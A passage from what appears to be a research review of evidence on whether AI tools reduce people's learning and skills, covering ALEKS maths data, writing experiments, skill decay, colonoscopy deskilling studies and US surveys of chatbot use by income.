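*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks instead of people, using two kinds of question on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. One kind is word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds by copying its reply. The other kind asks students to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to do with a chatbot.

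The data cover 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 27 per cent among college students and 9 per cent among middle-school students, and did not change detectably in Grade 5 (about age ten). Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the fall reversed an existing trend.

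Less time could simply mean that students worked more efficiently. To find out, Rismanchian and colleagues used results from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Some students take the test supervised at a test centre, and others take it unsupervised. The table shows how results on word problems changed relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters.

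| | Time spent | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised test | no change | −25% |
| Unsupervised test | −12% | +85% |

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If students had been getting 60 per cent of word problems right, these changes would take them to about 53 per cent under supervision and 74 per cent without it.

The response times, which cover about 12 million answers, are strong evidence that students were using AI. It is hard to think of another reason they would speed up on exactly the questions a chatbot can answer, and only when nobody was watching.

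The evidence that students knew less is weaker. Rismanchian and colleagues used only one randomly assigned question from each 30-question test, to avoid bias from the way the test adapts to each student. This left 6,698 supervised answers. The fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Chance alone would produce a fall of the estimated size about 3 to 6 times in 100, depending on the statistical test.

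The fall in supervised results and the rise in unsupervised ones could have separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain both. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will get more word problems right whether or not they have learned less. If new college students had also become weaker readers, perhaps because of school closures during the pandemic, they would do worse on supervised word problems even if AI had not affected their mathematical skills. The time students spent on supervised tests stayed steady, but this doesn't rule out weaker reading, because weaker readers may give wrong answers just as quickly. Testing the same students' reading would help separate the two explanations.

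The study also can't link any individual student's AI use to a failed test, because the students whose learning times fell are not the ones who took the placement tests, and the researchers never observed AI use directly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth had been an intern there, although the finding that students can complete ALEKS lessons without learning much is unfavorable to the product.

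Even if AI caused the whole fall on supervised tests, the loss was much smaller than in China. A 25 per cent fall in the odds equals about 0.16 SD, averaged over all students, including any who never used AI. If half of them had AI do their practice and the rest lost nothing, the loss per user would be about 0.3 SD, compared with the 0.84 SD that Strömberg and colleagues found in mathematics. The true gap between the two studies may be narrower, because comparing word problems with graph problems does not capture any loss that affected both.

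## Whether writing with AI weakens people's own writing

A student who copies a chatbot's answer to a word problem has skipped the whole problem. The effect on writing is harder to judge because an essay requires several skills, and AI can take over one while the writer still practises the others. The best-known study of writing with AI measured brain activity and caused alarm. In a much larger set of experiments, people who had written with AI later wrote without it, and their writing had improved.

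### What writing exercises

When a student uses AI to help with an essay, the skills she still practises depend on what she asks it to do. Writing an essay on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre involves choosing a position, finding reasons that support it, arranging them in an order a reader can follow, and putting them into words. When she revises, she may notice that her paragraph on bus fares contradicts her paragraph on poorer drivers.

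| What she asks for | Finding an argument | Ordering it | Choosing words | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for and against | Mostly AI | Student | Student | Student |
| An outline | Partly AI | AI | Student | Student |
| Comments on her draft | Student | Student | Student | Shared |
| A polished version of her draft | Student | Student | Mostly AI | Mostly AI |
| A finished essay | AI | AI | AI | AI |

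The skills overlap more than the table suggests. Writers often discover that an argument doesn't work when they can't get a sentence right, so a student who leaves the wording to AI may lose some practice at arguing too.

Most students say they use AI to improve their writing, brainstorm or do research rather than to write for them. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI writing suggestions, collected 129 first drafts of a proposal essay. Students reported using AI for 59 of them: to improve the writing in 39 cases, for research or ideas in 9, and to write part or all of the essay in 8. Petrova (2026) reports in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* that college students who had permission and guidance to use AI in their writing classes used it largely for brainstorming and research, and seldom had it write whole essays.

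### Students who skip the writing

Students' own reports may be too reassuring. In *Artificial Integrity*, Rismanchian, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of AI in work submitted by 81 American undergraduates. They recruited the students from philosophy courses to take an online course on intellectual virtues, which included short written answers, and told them only afterwards that the study was about AI use.

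An early summary, *Measuring Students’ Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, describes some of the ways the researchers detected chatbot use. They looked for signs that a student had pasted the question into a chatbot, and for hidden formatting in text copied from one. From these signs alone, they identified 18 students, or 23 per cent. Two people then closely read a sample of 15 per cent of the answers, which raised the share of students found to have let a chatbot answer at least one question to 36 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because they didn't read the other answers.

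The full study estimates it at 41 to 70 per cent, depending on which signals count as evidence. In a later paper, Rismanchian and colleagues report that 20 per cent of the students relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment, and that more than half of those who clearly used AI denied it. Studies that rely on students' own reports may therefore miss a lot of outsourcing.

The 20 per cent figure may not apply to ordinary coursework, because these students had signed up for an extra course as part of a study and may have cared less about it than about an essay for their degree. The study is good evidence that many students skip the practice when nobody is watching. Finding out whether they write worse as a result would require having them write without AI.

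### Brain activity and "cognitive debt"

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided 54 people into three groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Most were students at universities around Boston, according to the technology site The Decoder, and they had 20 minutes to answer each SAT essay question. Everyone wrote three essays this way over four months.

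Researchers recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays, using electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. From these signals, the researchers estimated connectivity, or how closely activity in different areas of the brain was linked. Connectivity was strongest in people writing with no tools, weaker in those using a search engine and weakest in those using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also had trouble quoting from the essays they had just written and felt the least ownership of them.

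Much of this follows from how the ChatGPT group worked. The Star's *'Writing is thinking'* (2025) reports that by the third session they were mostly copying and pasting. People can't be expected to quote sentences they didn't write, so the failure to quote is a sign that they hadn't done the writing rather than that their memories had got worse.

The lower connectivity in the EEG results also fits the idea that people put less mental work into an essay when ChatGPT writes it. The results can't show that those people would be less able to do the work without ChatGPT. A passenger's leg muscles likewise work less than a walker's, but this doesn't mean the passenger's legs have weakened. Higher connectivity isn't always better either, since people often need less brain activity for a task once they are good at it.

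A fourth session came closer to testing ability. The researchers took ChatGPT away from people who had been using it and gave it to people who had been writing alone. Those who lost ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in two of the brain's rhythms, alpha and beta, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. Those who gained it remembered more of their work.

Only 18 people took part in this session, so about nine switched in each direction. The people who lost ChatGPT had not written an unaided essay in the earlier sessions, so there was no baseline for measuring a decline. The group without tools had already practised three times. If the former ChatGPT users were less engaged than that group, they may have been newer to the task or less keen. Three 20-minute essays with ChatGPT over four months also probably did little to the writing of students who presumably wrote plenty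 of other things in that time.

Kosmyna told reporters that the sample was too small for firm conclusions and rejected claims that ChatGPT had made people stupid or lazy. She also noted that the people who switched to ChatGPT in the last session had even higher connectivity than before. That supports her view that the timing of AI use may matter, though the increase could also be an effect of using a new tool.

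Kosmyna and colleagues released the paper in June 2025 without peer review and appear to have revised it that December. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the work but argue that some of its results should be interpreted more conservatively. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the EEG findings yet. Later writing experiments can't fill that gap because they measured what people wrote, not their brain activity.

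### Cover letters written alone

In *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues tested how practising writing with AI affects people's later writing without it. In three experiments, adults recruited through Prolific took a short lesson on five principles of good writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate, then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter. Some practised with an AI tool that would rewrite the letter for them. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a different letter without AI, with copying and pasting blocked and a bonus for doing it well.

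The last experiment, with 2,003 people, compared practising alone, practising with AI, and not practising but reading a letter that AI had rewritten. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better each AI group's letters were than those of people who practised alone.

| | During practice | Test without AI | Test a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | +1.22 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
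| Only read an AI example | n/a | +0.37 | +0.32 |

A gain of 0.34 SD would move an average writer to about the 63rd percentile. Without the tool, people who had practised with it lost most of their advantage, but they still wrote better than those who had practised alone. They had also put in much less effort, making 74 per cent fewer keystrokes.

Lira and colleagues think people learned from the examples the AI produced. Advice such as "use fewer words" is vague until someone sees a wordy letter made concise. As evidence, they point to the group that only read an example letter. This group typed nothing and spent about three minutes less on the practice stage than people working alone, yet did as well as those who had used the tool. Experimenting with the AI seems to have had no measurable benefit beyond that of seeing one good letter.

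The quality of the example probably matters. In another of the experiments, people who practised with AI learned more than people who searched Google for sample letters and tips. They also learned more than people who received comments and a rewritten letter from professional editors, and the AI's rewritten letters were better than the editors'. A separate group of 150 people had predicted that the editors would help more than the AI.

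One weakness is that GPT-4o marked the letters, and people who have just studied a letter by AI may learn to write in a way that AI scores highly. Lira and colleagues got similar results with Anthropic's Claude, but that doesn't fully settle the matter, since both chatbots may favour the same kind of writing. As a better check, other participants read pairs of letters and judged which was more likely to get the writer an interview. On a scale from 0 to 1, letters by people who had practised with AI averaged 0.51, against 0.47 for those who had practised alone. So the improvement is real, but looks modest to human readers.

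These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that less effort means less learning, but easier to reconcile with the losses in school maths. A reader can see most of what makes a cover letter good and copy its short sentences and clear order, whereas the answer to an equation shows almost nothing about how to solve the next one. Lira and colleagues point out this difference themselves.

Baines, Patrao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of ChatGPT on student performance*, also found that students who used ChatGPT for one essay scored higher on a second essay written without it. But a single session with a good example is very different from a year in which AI rewrites everything a person sends. Lira and colleagues leave open whether repeated use would bring smaller gains, or losses.

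### Following writers for a term

Studies that last a term or longer are rarer, and most have trouble measuring what students can do alone. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) followed 283 Estonian undergraduates who wrote reflective essays and got comments on them from an AI tool of their choice. Students found the comments helpful about nine times in ten, but less often towards the end. The researchers had to use AI-detection software to estimate which essays the students had written themselves. When essays are written unsupervised, an apparent improvement over the term could come from the chatbot rather than the student.

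*A cynical pilot study on AI-assisted university student writing development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) separates the two better. Over a semester, 93 first-year students in Japan wrote five English essays, with one group revising with ChatGPT and the other without AI. The researchers compared the students' successive unrevised drafts for length, relevance, accuracy and variety of language. If having ChatGPT do the revising weakens writing, that group's later drafts should be worse. But with about 46 students in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 SD or more, nearly twice the gain from practising cover letters with AI.

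Massoud, Zhang and McQuilling (2026) tested university English learners before and after they used AI in a writing class. The groups were small and not equivalent. The two tests also required different genres, so a student who did better on the second may just have found that genre easier.

The clearest long comparison comes from Riva and colleagues' experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms, some of whom had an AI assistant for drafting patents. After three months, all the lawyers did a redlining task (marking corrections on a document) without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. These results show no evidence of harm, at least over three months.

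### Which writing skills researchers have tested without AI

Choosing words and revising are the best-tested skills, and the short-term results are mostly good. Participants in Lira and colleagues' study also had to organize a one-page letter, but they started from someone else's letter, so they didn't have to come up with the content. There is less evidence about finding an argument. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students wrote slightly better essays alone a week after using AI, but they also knew more about the topic, so it's hard to tell whether they had become better at arguing. In another experiment that Riva and colleagues review, with 117 university students, ChatGPT raised essay scores, but students learned no more about the subject and were no better at applying it elsewhere.

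Claims that AI weakens a writer's originality or personal style are still mostly assumptions. Teachers who marked the essays in Kosmyna's study called the ChatGPT ones "soulless", but those essays were written with AI, so the judgement doesn't show how their writers write without it. Whether AI weakens people's ability to organise a long piece of work, such as a dissertation, is also largely untested.

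The most important gap in the evidence may be the effect of having AI polish one's drafts for months, because improving writing was by far the most common use that students reported in *Think Before You Accept*. Rismanchian, who is not a native English speaker, had ChatGPT improve the English in his papers while the ideas remained his own. After several months, he told FutureEd for *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, "I realized that I cannot write anymore." He stopped using AI to write. One person's impression can't establish that his writing got worse, and he may have been comparing it with the chatbot's. But a withdrawal test could check his specific claim, while an experiment with one practice session could not.

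The writing experiments have tested adults, nearly all of whom learned to write at school before chatbots existed. Strömberg and colleagues' study of a Chinese county provides some evidence about teenagers. Pupils who took up AI lost marks in Chinese too, but those marks cover both reading and writing, so they don't show whether the pupils' writing got worse.

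## Whether trained people lose skills they stop practising

Most of the losses researchers have measured in pupils and students were failures to learn. Someone who already has a skill is less likely to lose it, because years of practice are hard to undo. Skills do fade when people stop using them altogether, and psychologists know roughly how fast, but AI seldom has that effect. The evidence that AI has made trained people worse is thin. The best-known study looked at Polish doctors who check the bowel for growths, and its design can't rule out other explanations for the result. Later studies in Norway and Japan found no clear loss.

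### How an unused skill fades

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published tests of his own memory for lists of meaningless syllables. He learned each list until he could recite it, waited, and then timed how long he needed to learn it again. After an hour, relearning took about 44 per cent less time than learning had. After a day the saving was 34 per cent, and after a month it was still 21 per cent. So he lost more in the first hour than in the rest of the month.

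People retain practical skills longer than nonsense syllables. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, covers skills that involve movement. For each month without use, people's accuracy fell by 0.08 SD and their speed by 0.06 SD. They lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. How quickly skills decline seems to depend on the type of task, how complex it is, and whether people occasionally get to perform it.

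Skills from a short course can fade almost completely. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying.

Mental procedures seem to fade faster than physical ones. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without practice, and that people lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones. The usual explanation is that physical tasks provide cues for what to do next. A motorcyclist feels the bike start to lean and corrects it, and each movement leads into the next. Closing a company's monthly accounts is a series of separate steps without such cues, so forgetting one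 step can halt the whole job. People also tend to keep practising physical skills long after they first get them right. The newer meta-analysis left out purely mental skills, so there is no equally good monthly rate of loss for algebra or essay writing.

People usually relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, as Ebbinghaus found with his lists. Researchers who average people's scores over several tries at a test can therefore overestimate how much they remembered, because some of the relearning happens during the test. Recovery isn't always quick, though. Tatel describes military research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the procedures for operating a tank's gun or missile launcher. Even quick relearning is of little use to a pilot who needs the skill within two minutes.

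These rates describe people who stopped completely, often soon after training. Maya, the invented writer, had practised for ten years, and while she used the chatbot she presumably still read its summaries and corrected some. Both should slow the loss, but correcting summaries may exercise her judgement of a finished text more than her ability to write one.

### German adults tested twice

Research on ageing gives a better idea of what happens to skills that people use less but don't abandon. Older adults score lower than younger ones on reading and arithmetic. Their skills may have declined from about the age of 30, but their schooling was also different. To separate the effects of ageing and schooling, Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025), in *Age and cognitive skills*, used German data on 3,263 people aged 16 to 65 who took the same kind of test twice, three and a half years apart.

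On average, people's literacy improved until about 46 and their numeracy until about 41. Literacy then fell slightly and numeracy fell more. Before the first test, participants had reported how often they did things like reading letters and e-mails or calculating prices and budgets, at work and at home. Among the 2,497 with jobs, those who used a skill more than the typical worker did not, on average, lose any of it at any age up to 65. Those who used it less began to lose it in their mid-thirties.

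The same pattern appeared within occupations. After 40, white-collar workers improved only if they used their skills a lot. Most blue-collar workers who used their skills a lot held steady, although their literacy still declined.

The result depends heavily on a correction for luck. Anyone who scores unusually well on a test was probably a little lucky, and will tend to do slightly worse next time even if nothing about them has changed. Frequent users score higher to begin with, so chance alone would make them appear to decline. The correction is sensible, but without it frequent users seem to lose numeracy after 40, so the raw scores don't show the contrast.

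The study also does not establish that disuse causes the decline. Hanushek and colleagues measured use before the change in skill, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but people whose health or interest is starting to fail may already be reading less. Such patterns can mislead. In the same data, people who drank more alcohol also kept their skills better after their early forties, probably because they happened to read and calculate more. The link between use and keeping skills remained strong when the researchers took account of health, exercise and drinking.

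The difference is modest. With occupation, education and sex held constant, people who did none of the listed activities at least monthly and people who did all of them differed by about 0.06 SD a year in literacy and 0.07 in numeracy. Newly trained people who stop using a practical skill can lose that much in a month. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that skills practised for decades fade slowly. If a chatbot took over most of someone's reading and arithmetic, the effect might take several years to show up in tests like these, so a three-month experiment would miss it.

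### Autopilots, satellite navigation, search engines and calculators

Airline pilots are the closest precedent for professionals who supervise a machine. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

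This agrees with the finding that mental procedures fade faster, but Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots got used to automation, so some of the weaknesses may already have existed then. Hand-flying can get worse too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann compared 126 airline pilots and found that those with less recent practice flew a manual approach less precisely.

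In a 2018 study described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team followed a group of accountants who had relied for more than ten years on automated accounting software that did not use AI. After the company took the software away, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a case study of one group, but it is useful because these were trained people who had handed over a whole procedure for years.

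The evidence that satellite navigation erodes drivers' spatial memory is weaker than its reputation suggests. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments without GPS. Those who had used it more over their lives tended to have worse spatial memory. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of them and found that the heaviest users had declined the most. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review of research on AI and thinking, asserts that this follow-up "confirmed" that GPS caused the decline. The follow-up can't confirm this, because it included only 13 people and they chose for themselves how much to use GPS. The original correlations, which the review gives as about −0.2, could also easily arise by chance among 50 people.

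The research on search engines measured something different. In one experiment in *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), people typed trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save their notes remembered less of the trivia later than those who believed it would erase them. They had made less effort to store facts they expected to look up, as people do with a shopping list, but had not lost any ability to remember. A large replication project in 2018 failed to reproduce another experiment from the same paper, in which hard questions seemed to make people think of computers.

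*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did at least as well at arithmetic on paper as those who didn't. The exception was Grade 4, at about age nine or ten, when sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Children of that age are still learning the arithmetic that the calculator does for them, so these pupils appear to have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one.

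These tools had quite different effects, and none is a close match for AI. The most worrying case is that of the accountants, who gave up an entire mental procedure for years. A professional using an AI that only flags things to look at still does much more of the work.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the camera's video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

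Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, and from then on used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at ordinary diagnostic examinations done without the AI, comparing those from about three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while the doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

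| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors alternated between working with AI and working without it, so the study measures how people perform without a tool they still use at other times. It contains no evidence on what happens when the tool is permanently removed. Some press accounts misdescribe the experiment, including Fortune (2025), which reported that the doctors did worse after having the tools "taken away".

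The patients also changed, which is a larger problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free slots to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the people on the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have dropped even if every doctor had been as skilled as before.

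Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced. They also point out that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, which should have raised the detection rate, but sedation made no clear difference in their own analysis. The later patients were slightly younger, which should have lowered the rate. The age adjustment only separated people under 60 from everyone else, and the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination.

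The last row of the table shows that examinations with AI had a lower detection rate than the original 28.4 per cent. Pooled randomised trials have found that AI raises the rate by about 8 points, so it should have risen if the patients and doctors in Poland had stayed the same. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could make up only part of the loss, which is how Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures. Or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas to find, and the doctors were as good as ever and got a small boost from the AI. The three percentages fit both explanations equally well.

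Detection rates from similar clinics that had no AI over the same months could have helped to decide between them. Without those rates, the study is a before-and-after comparison over one winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients among the possible explanations.

The fall was also uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4. The men's drop could be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them seen by the women. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest. Unusually high rates tend to come down, so luck could explain part of this pattern. But it can't easily explain the fall in the overall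 average, because doctors who had been unlucky in the autumn should have improved by about as much.

If the decline was real, a change in attention is a more plausible explanation than ordinary forgetting. These doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, not many fewer than the 795 they had done before, and people with decades of experience don't forget how to find adenomas in three months while looking for them every week. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the result surprised him and suggested that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. In an experiment that his team cites, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark something may keep waiting when it is off.

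van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter printed under the same title as the study, offer a kinder reading. They suggest that doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This could be a good trade while the AI is on. It is a bad one on the days when it is off, and nobody measured whether the doctors had in fact got better at anything else.

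The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations both before and after. The growths they missed were therefore probably less serious, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a small change. In a reply to van de Sande and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori reasonably call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

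### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory confirmation that the polyp is an adenoma.

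| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once they lost it, they did about as well as they had at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

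This counts against a large and lasting loss, but several things limit how far it contradicts the Polish result. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors even when it was on, so they may never have come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear after doctors stop using AI. If the doctors regained their old habits within a few weeks, most of the final phase would have come after they had recovered. Excluding small polyps could also have hidden a change, because AI helps most with those. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

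The less experienced group had about a year and a half more practice by the final phase than in the first, so they might have been expected to improve. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never had AI, so it can't rule out that AI slowed their learning, as it did in Tom's case. But other Norwegian research that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stayed flat after their first 300 colonoscopies.

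*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a longer period, from 2021 to 2023, at a single Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who were already good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced seemed to get better even when working without it. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the patients examined with and without AI were not fully alike, although the researchers tried to match them. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients examined without AI and 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, and concede that studies of deskilling have varied too much to allow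 a firm conclusion.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report an encouraging result for trainees. They looked back at the later independent work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. In such a small group, one or two talented doctors could produce that result.

Medical staff are more worried than these findings would justify. In a survey of American health-care workers published in June 2026, 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians said they feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, Scientific American reports. The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show that anyone's skills have declined, and some respondents may have been reacting to coverage of the Polish study. The same article cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence of deskilling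 among software engineers, but the developers in that experiment were learning an unfamiliar package, so the result was a failure to learn rather than a loss of existing skill.

### Call-centre workers during AI outages

In other work, AI seems to have left people better at the job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Tsipursky reports that access to it helped agents solve 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled agents.

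Occasional outages of the assistant showed how agents worked without it. Those who had been using it were still more productive than before they had it. The advantage was larger for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. If the agents had only been relying on the assistant, those who relied on it most should have done worst during the outages.

A likely reason is that the assistant showed them what a good reply looks like. Its suggestions drew on the conversations of the firm's best agents, and newer agents began to write more like them. In Lira and colleagues' experiments, people who read a well-written cover letter improved in much the same way. A marker on a colonoscopy screen gives doctors far less to learn from, because it shows where a growth is but not how to search for one.

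This is only indirect evidence about trained people. The agents who gained most were beginners, who had little skill to lose. The most skilled agents got slightly faster with the assistant, but the quality of their work fell a little. A beginner's progress during an outage also doesn't show whether an expert's ability lasts. The experiment with senior patent lawyers that Riva and colleagues describe is a better test, and the lawyers did better without AI after using it for three months. But that is a short time compared with the ten years that the accountants had relied on their software.

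### Learned skills and basic abilities under long use

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Cash and colleagues take a position between the alarming and the reassuring evidence. They argue that people run a real risk of losing learned skills when they hand a task over completely and so stop practising it. Dolan (2026), summarising their argument in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, writes that a doctor who relied on an automated imaging system without looking at the underlying images could lose some diagnostic skill. Cash and colleagues think basic abilities such as working memory are much safer.

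For learned skills, their argument depends on the word "completely". The research on disuse supports it well when people stop practising altogether, as the accountants did, but doesn't show how much practice is enough. The doctors in Poland, Norway and Japan all kept examining patients themselves, and most professionals who use AI now also still do the work themselves. As AI systems take on whole tasks instead of offering suggestions, more people will be in the accountants' position, and results from the earlier tools will be a less reliable guide.

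The claim about basic abilities is harder to test with evidence from older tools. Spatial memory is closer to a basic ability than flying or accounting is, so a clear decline among people who rely on satellite navigation would count against Cash and colleagues' claim, but thirteen drivers are too few to establish one. The German results don't settle the question either, because literacy and numeracy tests draw on both general abilities, such as attention and speed of thought, and what people have learned.

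Cash and colleagues leave open how long-term AI use affects people's awareness of their own thinking. They raise the possibility that users will come to remember an AI's ideas as their own. Such users would overestimate what they could still do alone and see no reason to practise it.

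## Which people use AI, and which use it in place of their own thinking

How much skill a group loses to AI depends on how many of its members use it and how much each user loses. Surveys can measure the first. In the United States, better-off adults are more likely to use chatbots, but teenagers from poorer homes are more likely to do most of their schoolwork with one. It is much harder to find out who uses AI instead of thinking, since few surveys cover it and some people who have AI do their work deny it.

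### Income and AI use in the United States

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that about half ever used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In autumn 2025, it surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 64 per cent used chatbots and 10 per cent did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026).

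| Family income | Adults who ever use chatbots | Teenagers who do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 41% | 20% |
| Middle | 49% | 15% |
| Higher | 66% | 7% |

The income bands differ between the two surveys. For teenagers, they are household incomes of less than $30,000 a year, $30,000 to just under $75,000, and $75,000 or more.

If every adult user lost the same amount of skill, the higher-income group's average loss would be 1.6 times the lower-income group's, because a larger share of higher-income adults use chatbots. The averages would be equal if each lower-income user lost 1.6 times as much as each higher-income user. Some of the gap in use may be due to age, because retired people often have low incomes and only 23 per cent of adults over 65 use chatbots. Awareness also matters, since one in five lower-income adults had heard nothing about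 chatbots, compared with one in 25 higher-income adults.

The gap may not close quickly. Six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. But some non-users still get answers from AI. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results, so at least one adult in nine reads these summaries without using a chatbot.

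Teenagers in the two lower income bands were clearly more likely to rely on chatbots than those in the highest band, though the difference between the two lower bands could be due to chance. Eighteen per cent of Black and 16 per cent of Hispanic teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots, compared with 6 per cent of White teenagers.

These figures measure heavy use, and heavy users don't always use AI in place of their own thinking. Pew asked about schoolwork done with a chatbot's "help", which covers both pupils who have it explain every mistake and pupils who copy every answer. A child with nobody at home to ask about algebra may be using the chatbot as a tutor. Still, heavy use is a reason for concern, because Strömberg and colleagues found that pupils who used AI for more hours a week lost more.

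### Age, sex and country

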